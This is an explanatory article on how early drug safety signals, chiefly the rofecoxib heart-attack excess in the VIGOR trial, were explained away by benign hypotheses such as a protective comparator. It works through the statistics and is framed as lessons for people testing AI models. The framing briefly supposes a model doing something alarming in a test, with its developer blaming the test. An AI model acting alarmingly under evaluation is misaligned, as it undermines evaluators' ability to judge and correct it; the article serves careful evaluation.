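# Early drug safety signals explained away with benign hypotheses, and what AI evaluators can learn from them

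## What a safety signal is, and when an innocent explanation should weaken it

A safety signal is a pattern in trial or monitoring data that suggests a harm but does not yet prove it. The pattern may be a few more heart attacks among people who took a new drug than among people who did not, or a rise in a liver enzyme in the blood of those who took it. Regulators distinguish a signal from a conclusion about harm. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment* (2005) makes interpreting a signal a separate stage, which comes before describing it as a potential risk.

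When a safety signal appears, someone has to decide whether the drug causes the harm or a benign hypothesis is true, meaning an explanation in which the drug is not at fault. The painkiller rofecoxib, the diabetes drug troglitazone and the hepatitis B drug fialuridine all produced warning signs in trials, and each time the people responsible had an innocent explanation. Some alarms about other drugs really were innocent. People who test AI models face the same kind of choice when a model does something alarming during a test and its developer can blame either the model or the test. Medicine has a longer record of these choices, and in many cases people eventually learned which explanation was right.

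### From the patient to the regulator

In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people over sixty take a new sleeping pill and another 1,000 take an older one. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. One patient, a man of 66, has a heart attack.

His heart attack is an adverse event under eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, which defines the term as any bad medical occurrence in someone taking a drug, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. (The eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations, and an IND is the application under which a company tests a new drug in people.) FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), a draft guidance since replaced, makes clear that abnormal laboratory results and events in patients on a placebo also count. An adverse event is serious if it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth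 defect.

The investigator is the doctor who runs the trial at the man's hospital. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigator reports* (2011) requires investigators to report every serious adverse event immediately to the sponsor (the company or body that runs the whole trial) and to give an opinion on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The investigator knows the man's chart and smoking habit, but not which pill he took or what has happened at other hospitals.

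The sponsor receives the reports from every hospital and makes its own judgement about cause. *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators* (Eglovitch, 2025) describes the final guidance of December 2025, under which an event qualifies for an urgent report to the FDA only if it is serious, it is unexpected, and there is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it. An event can be unexpected because of its severity as well as its kind. If the sponsor's brochure for investigators mentions only raised liver enzymes, then death of liver tissue is unexpected. The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report after deciding that the event qualifies, or 7 after first hearing of it if the reaction is unexpected and fatal or life-threatening. The report is not an admission that the drug caused the event.

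One case is stronger evidence against a drug when the event is rare without it. Under the eCFR rule, a single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction strongly linked to drugs, is enough to suspect the drug. One or a few tendon ruptures may also be enough, because they are rare in most trial populations. For events that patients' age or disease would cause anyway, the rule calls for a comparison of rates between the treated group and a control group. Ball goes further in *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide*, arguing that few events of any kind can be attributed to a drug from one case or a handful. For example, a heart attack in a 66-year-old man taking a sleeping pill is almost no evidence about the pill, however carefully his doctor examines him.

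So the decisive information is the count in each arm of the trial, which most people involved cannot see while the trial is running. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes what each group can see. Ethics boards generally see only pooled figures, and the sponsor's site monitors read individual case forms without knowing the treatment. The data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside clinicians and at least one statistician, is often the only body that has the results split by arm during the trial. US rules require such a board only in certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious illness.

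The board can recommend that the sponsor stop or change the trial, but the sponsor decides. If the board wants no change, its report may be a single sentence, so that the sponsor learns nothing about the counts. Boards usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. They also have to allow for the added chance of a false alarm with each extra look at the data.

*Updated FDA Guidance on Sponsor Responsibilities for IND Safety Assessments*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, describes two ways in the FDA's 2021 draft for a sponsor to monitor events that are common among the patients in a trial. The sponsor can set in advance the rate of, say, heart attacks expected in such patients without the drug, and compare the arms only if the total passes a trigger. Or it can have someone compare the arms at regular intervals. The 2025 version, Eglovitch reports, changes the recommended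 methods so that fewer people need to know which treatment each patient received.

The regulator comes last in this chain. During the trial, the FDA receives urgent reports of the events that the sponsor judges to qualify, not of every heart attack. European regulators also want reports of cases that only the investigator attributes to the drug because, according to Ball, they worry that a sponsor might miss a signal. Events that the trial is designed to count, such as deaths in a trial of a heart drug, are normally reported to the regulator under the trial's own protocol.

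### Relative risk, confidence intervals and comparators

Suppose the sleeping pill trial ends with 24 heart attacks among the 1,000 people on the new pill and 8 among the 1,000 on the older one. The relative risk is the event rate in one arm divided by the rate in the other, which here is 2.4% divided by 0.8%, or 3. The absolute difference is 16 extra heart attacks per 1,000 people, which can't be worked out from the ratio alone.

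With only 32 events, chance could have changed the observed ratio considerably. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true ratios that fit the data, computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95 trials out of 100. The usual calculation for a relative risk uses logarithms. The standard error here is √(1/24 − 1/1000 + 1/8 − 1/1000), about 0.406, and the interval runs from e^(ln 3 − 1.96 × 0.406) to e^(ln 3 + 1.96 × 0.406), or from 1.35 to 6.65. The interval excludes 1, the value for "no difference", but the true ratio remains very uncertain, since a small increase in risk and a sixfold one both fit the data.

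A ratio of 3 doesn't show which pill changed the risk of a heart attack. If the other 1,000 people had taken a placebo, an inert pill, a true difference could only come from the new pill. But the older pill is an active comparator, a drug with effects of its own, so the same 24 and 8 could arise because the new pill causes heart attacks or because the older one prevents them. Sponsors accept this ambiguity for good reasons, since it may be wrong to leave patients untreated and doctors want to know which of two drugs to prescribe. A third arm on placebo would be a discriminating test, an observation on which the harmful and benign hypotheses predict different results. The placebo arm should have about 24 heart attacks if the older pill protects and the new one is harmless, and about 8 if the older pill does nothing.

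### The arithmetic of explaining away

To explain away a harm is to lower one's belief in it because another cause could account for the same data. Probability theory fixes how far that belief should fall. Write H for the hypothesis that the new pill doubles the risk of a heart attack, and not-H for the hypothesis that it leaves the risk alone. Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

P(H | data) / P(not-H | data) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(data | H) / P(data | not-H)]

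The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of harm after the trial. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

This calculation assumes that the older pill has no effect on the heart. If the new pill is harmless too, each of the 32 heart attacks is equally likely to occur in either arm, and the probability of exactly 24 on the new pill and 8 on the older one is 0.24%. If the new pill doubles the risk, each heart attack has a two-in-three chance of occurring in its arm, and the same split has a probability of 9.5%. The likelihood ratio is about 39. A doctor who gave the pill a 10% chance of harming the heart would multiply prior odds of 1 to 9 by 39 to get posterior odds of 39 to 9, a probability of 81%. A colleague who started at 1% would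 apply the same ratio and end at 28%.

Now let B be the benign hypothesis that the older pill protects the heart. H and B concern two different pills, so before the trial news about one has no bearing on the other. The result ties them together, because either could produce it, and if B turns out to be true then H loses some of its support. When B is uncertain, the probability of the data under H is an average over the two possibilities:

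P(data | H) = P(B) × P(data | H and B) + P(not-B) × P(data | H and not-B)

and likewise under not-H. For the doctor who began at one in ten, the results are these.

| Assumption about the older pill | Likelihood ratio for harm | Probability that the new pill does harm |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the heart | 39 | 81% |
| 1 chance in 100 that it prevents two thirds of heart attacks | 23 | 72% |
| Even chance that it prevents two thirds | 0.86 | 9% |
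| Certain to prevent two thirds | 0.28 | 3% |
| Certain to prevent a quarter | 8.8 | 49% |

The size of the older pill's protective effect matters because the pill would have to prevent two thirds of heart attacks to account for the whole difference between 24 and 8. If it prevented a quarter, the expected ratio would be 1.33, just below the bottom of the confidence interval. Even if the doctor were certain of that smaller effect, the probability of harm would still be nearly five times the doctor's initial estimate.

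The evidence for B matters just as much. If someone thinks of the protective effect only after seeing the result, and it had a 1% chance of being real before the trial, it barely helps the new pill. The trial raises the probability of B from 1% to about 11%, but the 72% in the table already includes that increase. A sponsor who cites the 24 and 8 heart attacks as proof that the older pill protects, and then cites that protection to clear the new pill, has counted the same heart attacks twice. Further support for B has to come from other evidence, such as trials of the older pill against placebo.

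H and B can also both be true. In the table's last row, the older pill certainly protects, and the probability that the new pill also does harm is close to one half. If both effects are real, the expected ratio is 2 / 0.75, or 2.67, which is closer to the observed 3 than either effect produces alone. Proving that the comparator protects therefore doesn't prove that the new drug is safe, and the useful question is how much of the excess remains after subtracting the proven part of the innocent explanation.

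### Four innocent explanations and one problem of counting

Four benign hypotheses come up again and again, and each one commits its supporters to a prediction.

One innocent explanation for a safety signal is that the comparator drug protected patients. This was the main defence of rofecoxib after VIGOR, a large trial against the older painkiller naproxen. If it is correct, patients on placebo should do as badly as patients on the new drug.

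People who call an effect mild and reversible accept that the drug causes, say, a rise in liver enzymes, but deny that the rise leads to serious harm. If they are right, enzyme levels should settle and no patient should go on to liver failure. Doctors should stop expecting this when a patient with liver-cell injury also has jaundice, because under Hy's law, roughly one in ten such cases caused by a drug leads to death or transplant.

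One innocent explanation is that the patient's underlying disease caused the event, which is plausible because sick people do get sicker. If that is right, similar patients who never took the drug should have the same events, at the same rate and with the same timing. A trial without a control group can't test this.

Chance is in principle the hardest of the four explanations to dismiss, but it is often the easiest to test. If chance explains the signal, the relative risk should move towards 1 as more patients are counted. The number of comparisons also matters. If a sponsor tabulates 100 kinds of adverse event for a harmless drug and treats as notable any difference that chance would produce less than one time in twenty, about five will look notable.

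Counting rules are a separate matter from these hypotheses because they change the data the hypotheses have to explain. They determine the date the count closes, whether it includes a heart attack a week after the last pill, and how each event is classified. Removing six late heart attacks from the new pill's 24 lowers the relative risk to 2.25, with an interval from 0.98 to 5.15. That interval includes 1, so a reader who sees only the lower count may conclude that there is nothing to explain.

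### Honest mistakes, motivated readings and hindsight

An explanation can be honest and still wrong. If good earlier trials had established a 50% chance that the older pill prevented two thirds of heart attacks, a sponsor who estimated a 9% chance that its own drug was harmful would have reasoned well, but might still have been selling a dangerous drug. A motivated reading, by contrast, is accepted on weaker evidence because its conclusion is welcome. Psychologists have produced this effect in experiments, and it does not require anyone to lie.

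One way to check an innocent explanation is to imagine the results with the arms swapped. If the new pill had 8 heart attacks and the older one 24, would the sponsor have said that the older pill must be harmful, or that its new pill protects the heart? Anyone who attributes the difference to whichever pill suits them is not weighing evidence. This check matters because US rules leave the judgement about cause to the sponsor, which has a financial interest in the answer. For monitoring boards, the FDA advises against members with a financial interest in the result, and usually also against people known for strong views about the treatment.

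The outcome of a case is a poor guide to which kind of error took place, and an even poorer guide to how often innocent explanations fail. People write about the cases that ended in deaths, withdrawals and lawsuits. If sponsors attributed 200 signals to something harmless and 20 later proved to be real harms, a history of those 20 would show the innocent explanation failing every time, even though it was right in 90% of cases. Studying disasters can show how a bad explanation survived and which test would have exposed it, but estimating how much to trust the next innocent explanation also requires the other 180 cases, which hardly anyone writes up.

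## The comparator explanation: rofecoxib, naproxen and the VIGOR trial

Rofecoxib was an arthritis painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial showed more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. Four and a half years earlier, Merck had seen an even larger excess of heart attacks in VIGOR, a trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck concluded then that rofecoxib was harmless to the heart and that naproxen had protected the patients who took it.

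Merck's explanation, that naproxen protected the heart, had a plausible mechanism and was supported by laboratory data and several comparisons with placebo. But if rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin, the standard drug for preventing them.

### Why researchers suspected a heart risk before VIGOR

Rofecoxib, naproxen, ibuprofen and aspirin are all non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs). They block cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme the body uses to make a family of chemical messengers. A cell frees a fatty acid called arachidonic acid from its membrane, COX converts the acid into an intermediate compound, and other enzymes turn that compound into the final messenger, which differs from tissue to tissue (Mitchell and Kirkby, 2018, *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*). Platelets, the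 blood cells that clump together to form a clot, make thromboxane, which promotes clumping and narrows blood vessels. Blood vessel walls make mostly prostacyclin, which inhibits clumping and widens the vessels.

The enzyme has two forms. COX-1 is present in most tissues, helps protect the stomach lining and is the only form in platelets. COX-2 appears mainly where there is inflammation, though biologists now know it also works continuously in the kidney, brain and gut. Older NSAIDs block both forms, so they relieve pain but can also cause stomach ulcers. Merck developed rofecoxib to block COX-2 alone and spare the stomach.

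A selective COX-2 inhibitor could make blood clot more easily. If vessel walls need COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which inhibits clotting, the drug lowers prostacyclin while platelets keep making thromboxane, which promotes clotting. Older NSAIDs lower both. Aspirin tends to make blood clot less easily, because it permanently disables the COX-1 in platelets, which have no nucleus and cannot replace the enzyme.

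Merck knew of this possibility before VIGOR. In *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), a briefing for the FDA's outside advisers, the company wrote that the possibility arose in the months before its first large arthritis trials ended. Researchers had found that rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib, reduced the amount of a prostacyclin breakdown product in people's urine. In 1998, Merck sent the rofecoxib data to the FDA and set up panels of outside specialists to review possible clotting events in its later trials without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

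The idea that some older NSAIDs might protect the heart by blocking COX-1 was also in the medical literature by 1995. So Merck did not invent the naproxen explanation to fit a bad result, and a fair observer in 2000 would have given it a non-negligible probability.

Merck's first eight arthritis trials, with about 5,400 patients, had shown no excess of clotting events with rofecoxib. The relative risk against other NSAIDs was 0.92 (confidence interval 0.50 to 1.67). Few of these patients took placebo, and the trials used lower doses than VIGOR did.

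### VIGOR's design and results

Merck ran VIGOR to show that rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach, so that the FDA would let the company remove the standard NSAID stomach warning from the label. The trial lasted from January 1999 to March 2000 and enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. The other half took 500 mg of naproxen twice a day, a common dose, and there was no placebo arm. The median patient stayed on treatment for nine months.

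Merck also tried to exclude people who took aspirin to protect the heart, because aspirin harms the stomach and would have made the two drugs' effects on the stomach harder to compare. It reported the results in *VIOXX Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research Study (VIGOR)* (2001), its briefing for an FDA advisory committee that met on 8 February 2001. The rates below are per 100 patient-years, where one patient-year is one patient followed for one year. Thrombotic events involve a clot, and include heart attacks, most strokes and clots in the legs.

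| Outcome | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk on rofecoxib (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeds and similar stomach events | 2.08 | 4.49 | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.64) |
| Complicated stomach events | 0.59 | 1.37 | 0.43 (0.24 to 0.78) |
| All thrombotic events | 1.67 (45 patients) | 0.70 (19 patients) | 2.38 (1.39 to 4.00) |
| Heart attacks | 0.74 (20 patients) | 0.15 (4 patients) | 5.0 (1.7 to 14) |
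| Strokes | 0.41 (11 patients) | 0.33 (9 patients) | 1.2 (0.5 to 2.9) |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 0.26 (7 patients) | 0.26 (7 patients) | 1.0 (0.35 to 2.9) |

For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, about 8 fewer had a complicated stomach event on rofecoxib than on naproxen, but about 10 more had a thrombotic event. Heart attacks made up most of that excess. The trial's first publication counted fewer of them because it left out events reported after a cut-off date. With all 24 included, there were 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. The ratio is still very uncertain, with an exact interval from 1.68 to 20.1, but the whole interval is well above 1.

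Merck described the result as a 58% lower risk of thrombotic events on naproxen, rather than a higher risk on rofecoxib. The arithmetic is the same, but Merck's wording leads readers to assume that naproxen caused the difference.

The missing aspirin explains part of the harm but not the difference between the arms. Despite the entry rules, 321 patients (4%) had a medical history for which doctors recommend daily aspirin. They had 18 of the 64 thrombotic events, and Merck's percentages imply that about 15 of these occurred on rofecoxib and 3 on naproxen. Excluding these patients leaves about 30 events on rofecoxib and 16 on naproxen, a ratio of 1.9.

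### Merck's case for naproxen

The laboratory evidence that naproxen inhibits platelets was good. In one study, Merck gave volunteers six days of naproxen, ibuprofen, diclofenac (another older NSAID), rofecoxib or placebo and measured how much thromboxane their platelets could still make. On average between doses, naproxen cut production by 95%, ibuprofen by 87% and diclofenac by 50%, while rofecoxib made no meaningful difference. Just before the next dose, when the effect should be weakest, naproxen still inhibited platelet clumping by 93%, but ibuprofen's effect had largely worn off. In a separate study, low-dose aspirin inhibited clumping by 92%. Only eight people took naproxen, but their results ranged only from 90% to 96%.

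Researchers think that a drug protects the heart only if it blocks thromboxane almost completely and all the time. Of the older NSAIDs that Merck tested, only naproxen did this. Bleeding reports in VIGOR also suggested that naproxen was affecting patients' platelets. Patients on naproxen reported nosebleeds 3.5 times as often as those on rofecoxib, and bruising 2.1 times as often.

Nobody had tested whether naproxen prevents heart attacks, so Merck pointed to related drugs. In a trial of 464 patients who had just been treated for a heart attack, those on flurbiprofen had about 70% fewer further heart attacks over six months than those on placebo. This was the only one of Merck's examples with an effect close to the size needed to explain VIGOR's result. But these patients had freshly damaged arteries and a far higher risk of a clot than the typical VIGOR patient, a 58-year-old woman with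 arthritis.

Merck's best argument was a comparison across all its trials. If naproxen was the unusual drug, rofecoxib should look no worse than placebo or the other painkillers. By September 2000 the company had data on more than 28,000 patients, and it counted cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes together. The figures below invert Merck's ratios, so a number above 1 means more events on rofecoxib.

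| Comparator | Relative risk on rofecoxib (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Naproxen | 1.69 (1.06 to 2.70) |
| Other older NSAIDs | 0.79 (0.40 to 1.56) |
| Placebo | 0.84 (0.51 to 1.37) |

Much of the placebo data came from two unfinished trials in older people with early Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems, in which 32 of 1,041 patients on rofecoxib had a thrombotic event, against 40 of 1,050 on placebo. Comparison with placebo could distinguish harm from rofecoxib from protection by naproxen, and in 2000 the results matched the benign hypothesis. Merck conceded that VIGOR alone could not show which drug was responsible, but argued that the evidence as a whole favoured the view that naproxen was protective and rofecoxib neutral.

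### How much would naproxen have to prevent?

If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, patients taking it in VIGOR would have had heart attacks at the same rate as if they were untreated. Naproxen would then have cut that rate from 0.74 to 0.15, or by 80%, and the rate of all thrombotic events by 58%.

The FDA medical officer who reviewed VIGOR compared the 58% with the effect of aspirin, which reduces cardiovascular events by 25 to 30% against placebo. This account comes from Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Important New Cardiovascular Safety Warning for Rofecoxib (VIOXX)* (2002), an article in a consumer newsletter that advised readers to avoid the drug. The officer did not dismiss Merck's explanation entirely, but he noted that naproxen's effect on platelets is short-lived while aspirin's is irreversible, and that no study had shown naproxen to prevent heart attacks. He also thought that Merck's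 earlier trials might have missed a heart risk because most were short and used low doses.

If naproxen had the full effect of aspirin, multiplying VIGOR's relative risk of 2.38 by 0.75 or 0.70 would remove that effect and leave a relative risk of about 1.7 to 1.8 unexplained. For heart attacks alone, the same adjustment would leave about 3.5 to 3.75.

In its 2005 briefing, Merck replied that the statistical uncertainty left room for an aspirin-like effect. This is just about true for all thrombotic events, where the confidence interval for naproxen's benefit ran from 28% to 75%, but not for heart attacks, where it ran from 42% to 93%.

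A binomial calculation makes the comparison more precise. VIGOR had 24 heart attacks, 4 of them on naproxen, and the two arms were almost equal in size and length of follow-up. Let r be the factor by which rofecoxib multiplies the risk of a heart attack and s the factor by which naproxen does. Any given heart attack then falls in the naproxen arm with probability p = s / (s + r). If naproxen cuts the risk by 25% and rofecoxib does nothing, p is 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%. The chance of seeing 4 or fewer on naproxen is the sum, for k from 0 to 4, of:

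C(24, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(24 − k)

where C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k heart attacks out of 24. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for all 64 thrombotic events, 19 of them on naproxen.

| Assumed effects | Chance of 4 or fewer of 24 heart attacks on naproxen | Chance of 19 or fewer of 64 thrombotic events on naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drug has any effect | 0.08% | 0.08% |
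| Naproxen cuts risk by 25%, rofecoxib neutral | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Naproxen cuts risk by 44%, rofecoxib neutral | 3.5% | 18% |
| Rofecoxib doubles risk, naproxen neutral | 5.9% | 32% |
| Rofecoxib doubles risk, naproxen cuts it by 25% | 17.5% | 72% |

Of the explanations in the table, the assumption that both drugs had an effect fits the data best. Chance alone fits very poorly, and so does the assumption that rofecoxib was neutral and naproxen was as protective as aspirin. The newsletter had suggested in 2002, without the arithmetic, that naproxen had protected patients and rofecoxib had harmed them.

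### What the calculation does not prove

These percentages are the chances of the result if an assumption is true, not the chances that the assumption is true. To compare two assumptions, we need the likelihood ratio for the exact split of 20 and 4. That split has a probability of 3.9% if rofecoxib doubles the risk and naproxen does nothing, and 0.5% if naproxen cuts the risk by 25% and rofecoxib does nothing. The ratio is 8 in favour of harm from rofecoxib. If naproxen cuts the risk by 44% instead, the ratio drops to 1.6, which is very weak evidence. So the conclusion depends on how large an effect of naproxen seemed plausible before seeing the result.

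The calculation also cannot refute the claim that naproxen prevents 80% of heart attacks. The chance of 4 or fewer heart attacks in the naproxen group is 63% if that claim is true, and also 63% if naproxen does nothing and rofecoxib multiplies the risk by five. Only information from outside VIGOR can distinguish these two explanations.

Heart attacks were also the outcome with the most striking imbalance, and people tend to pick out such outcomes after seeing the results. The wider count of 64 events is less open to this problem, and a 44% benefit from naproxen is not especially surprising in that count. The doubling in the table is itself an assumption. It is close to what a placebo trial found in 2004, so those two rows benefit from hindsight that nobody had in 2001.

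### Why the early placebo comparisons reassured too much

VIGOR tested 50 mg of rofecoxib. Merck's placebo trials in memory loss used 25 mg, and the average dose in the first arthritis trials was about the same, so these data could not show that 50 mg was safe. Merck argued that dose made no difference, because patients on about 25 mg in the arthritis trials had nearly the same rate of thrombotic events as patients on 50 mg in VIGOR. But patients in the earlier trials were about five years older on average and had osteoarthritis, while VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of dying from heart disease. Merck's observation that the naproxen arm had about half the event rate of every other group has the same problem, because it also compares different patients across trials.

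The comparison with "other NSAIDs" had a different weakness. In the first arthritis trials, diclofenac accounted for 69% of the comparator treatment and ibuprofen for 27%. If diclofenac also raises the risk of heart attacks, a drug that is no worse than diclofenac may still be harmful. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* (Varga, Sabzwari and Vargova, 2017) cites a later meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) by McGettigan and Henry that found a relative risk of 1.40 for diclofenac.

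Most of the events in Merck's pooled comparison with naproxen, 53 of 84, also came from VIGOR. In the remaining trials, patients on rofecoxib had 22 events in about 1,900 patient-years and patients on naproxen had 9 in about 1,000, a rate ratio of 1.3. These are too few events to establish any difference, so the pooled result adds little independent support for the hypothesis that naproxen was protective.

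The placebo data are harder to discount, and they gave Merck evidence for its position. In the memory-loss trials, the interim confidence interval had an upper limit of 1.35, which rules out a doubling of risk in those patients over that period at 25 mg, half of VIGOR's dose. When the trials finished in 2003, the relative risk was 1.01, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.53. But 36 patients on rofecoxib had died while on treatment or soon after it, against 19 on placebo. Merck saw no pattern in the causes that pointed to the drug, although 11 of the rofecoxib deaths and 5 of the placebo deaths were thrombotic.

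The critics' own comparison was weaker than it looked. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) cites an earlier analysis by Topol's group, which compared the yearly heart attack rate on rofecoxib, 0.74%, with the 0.52% rate in the placebo groups of several heart disease prevention trials. Those trials did not require patients to have rheumatoid arthritis, so the comparison has the same flaw as Merck's. The same placebo rate also supports Merck's explanation, because the naproxen rate in VIGOR, 0.15%, is about 70% lower. There were only four heart attacks on naproxen, however, so chance may account for a good part of that gap.

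### What later studies found about naproxen

After VIGOR, researchers looked for heart attacks in the records of people who had taken these drugs in ordinary care. Karha and Topol list several such studies. Ray and colleagues studied 378,776 people on Tennessee's public health insurance. They found a relative risk of 1.93 for heart attack or cardiac death among new users of 50 mg of rofecoxib, compared with people not taking NSAIDs, and only mild protection from naproxen. In California, Graham and colleagues found an odds ratio of 3.15 (a measure close to relative risk when events are rare) for rofecoxib doses above 25 mg. But Mamdani and colleagues found no increase in heart attacks on rofecoxib.

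Merck gave such observational studies less weight than its trials, arguing that doctors and insurers steered the new drugs towards patients who were already sicker. That bias is real and would exaggerate the harm from rofecoxib. It also makes these studies a poor way to measure a modest benefit from naproxen.

The best estimate of naproxen's protective effect from observational studies was small. A pooled analysis of eleven studies put the relative risk at 0.86, a 14% reduction, according to *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events in the Randomized, Controlled Alzheimer's Disease Anti-Inflammatory Prevention Trial (ADAPT)* (2006). The paper also reports criticisms by David Graham, the FDA researcher who led the California study, of the three studies that showed the most protection. One compared naproxen mainly with ibuprofen instead of with no drug. Another included bleeding around the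 brain among its outcomes, which aspirin-like drugs would not be expected to prevent. In the third, past users of naproxen had as much protection as current users, which suggests that the people who took it were healthier to begin with.

ADAPT randomly assigned people to naproxen or placebo, a comparison VIGOR had not made. It enrolled 2,528 people aged 70 or over with a family history of Alzheimer's-like dementia, to test whether naproxen or celecoxib could prevent the disease. The investigators stopped treatment on 17 December 2004, after another trial had reported heart risks with celecoxib. By then, 40 of 713 people on naproxen had died of a cardiovascular cause or had a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, compared with 37 of 1,070 on placebo. The hazard ratio, a relative risk that allows for how long each person was followed, was 1.63,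 with a confidence interval from 1.04 to 2.55.

ADAPT's data pointed to naproxen harming the heart, but the investigators called them suggestive, not definitive, because they had stopped the trial early and had not designed it to measure heart disease. They also relied largely on what participants told interviewers. Participants took 220 mg of naproxen sodium twice a day, equivalent to about 200 mg of naproxen per dose, which is less than half of the 500 mg that VIGOR's patients took. Merck argued that the lower dose could not show what 500 mg does, a reasonable objection because the proposed benefit requires nearly continuous suppression of platelets. ADAPT makes a large general benefit from naproxen hard to believe, but it did not test whether naproxen protects the heart at VIGOR's dose.

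Other evidence was more favorable to Merck's view. In TARGET, a trial of over 18,000 patients published in 2004, another COX-2 drug, lumiracoxib, had a hazard ratio of 1.46 against naproxen and 0.76 against ibuprofen. The results point the way they would if naproxen were protective, but both confidence intervals included 1 and the difference between the results was not statistically significant.

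Varga and colleagues report a later meta-analysis by Trelle and colleagues of 31 randomised trials with 116,429 patients. Compared with placebo, the relative risk of a heart attack was 0.82 on naproxen (interval 0.37 to 1.67) and 2.12 on rofecoxib (1.26 to 3.56). Even the lower end of the naproxen interval, a 63% reduction in risk, is less than the 80% reduction needed to explain the VIGOR result. McGettigan and Henry's later review of observational studies found a relative risk of 0.97 for naproxen (0.87 to 1.07).

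Dividing 2.12 by 0.82 gives an expected ratio of 2.6 between the two drugs, so chance probably inflated VIGOR's ratio of 5, even though the harm was real. A small benefit from high-dose naproxen remains possible. But Mitchell and Kirkby conclude from two later trials that older NSAIDs, including naproxen, carry at least as much heart risk as celecoxib. One of those trials, PRECISION, compared naproxen with celecoxib and ibuprofen but had no placebo arm, so, like VIGOR, it can't show which drug changed the risk.

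### APPROVe and the years between

APPROVe, a trial designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented new colon polyps, settled the question about the drug. It enrolled 2,586 patients who had had polyps removed and gave them either 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo for up to three years. New polyps appeared in 40.9% of patients on rofecoxib and 54.8% on placebo. But in the preliminary data that Merck presented to the FDA's advisers in 2005, 45 patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed thrombotic event, against 25 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.96 (confidence interval 1.20 to 3.19). The final relative risk was 1.92, based on 1.5 events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo.

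APPROVe compared rofecoxib with a placebo, so a protective comparator could not explain the excess. The trial used half of VIGOR's dose and, as Karha and Topol point out, excluded people with a history of cardiovascular disease. Merck stressed that the two groups had separated only after 18 months, but that claim depends on how one counts the events. APPROVe's estimate was also higher than the 1.01 from the memory-loss trials, which used the same dose. The two confidence intervals overlap between 1.20 and 1.53, so chance may have pushed one estimate too high and the other too low.

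APPROVe did not rule out that naproxen had protected patients in VIGOR, and in 2005 Merck still thought it might have. If rofecoxib multiplies the risk by 1.92 and naproxen reduces it by a quarter, the expected risk ratio in VIGOR is 2.6, close to the observed 2.38 for all thrombotic events. Merck may have been partly right about naproxen, but it was wrong to treat that possible benefit as a reason to conclude that rofecoxib did no harm.

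The dates show how long patients and doctors worked with the wrong conclusion.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2000 | APPROVe begins to enrol patients |
| 17 March 2000 | VIGOR ends, and Merck has preliminary results that month |
| 8 February 2001 | FDA advisory committee discusses VIGOR |
| 2002, by June | Rofecoxib's label describes the heart findings and advises caution in patients with coronary heart disease |
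| October 2002 | Merck finishes a protocol to study cardiovascular outcomes |
| 17 September 2004 | APPROVe's safety board recommends that patients stop treatment |
| 30 September 2004 | Merck withdraws rofecoxib |

Rofecoxib's label changed about two years after VIGOR ended. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, the new warning told doctors that the drug was no substitute for aspirin and that patients should not stop taking aspirin-like drugs. That advice addressed rofecoxib's lack of protection against heart attacks more directly than the possibility that it caused them.

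Fifty-four months passed between the end of VIGOR and the withdrawal. Some of that time was unavoidable, since a placebo-controlled trial takes years and patients with severe arthritis can't easily go without a painkiller. But Merck took 31 months to complete a protocol for studying the heart risk. It considered and rejected a trial in patients with acute heart disease, then decided to combine APPROVe with two other placebo trials in cancer and cancer prevention, which began in 2002 and 2003. The three would have covered more than 25,000 patients, but APPROVe stopped before the board meant to monitor them together had met.

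Karha and Topol blame the delay for tens of thousands of heart attacks and strokes. This is an estimate by critics, and it depends on how many people took the drug, at what dose and for how long. At the rates seen in APPROVe, treating 1,000 similar patients for a year would cause about 7 additional thrombotic events. APPROVe began enrolling patients before VIGOR ended, so VIGOR's result probably did not bring the decisive answer any sooner.

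## Counting rules that shrink a signal: cut-off dates, censoring and event labels

Merck took the number of heart attacks in VIGOR for granted when it argued about naproxen, but there was more than one count. The FDA's advisers were shown a count of 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. The trial's paper, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, gave percentages based on 17 and 4. Choices about when to close a count, how long to follow patients and what to call each event can shrink a signal before anyone argues about its cause.

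### VIGOR's closing date for heart attacks

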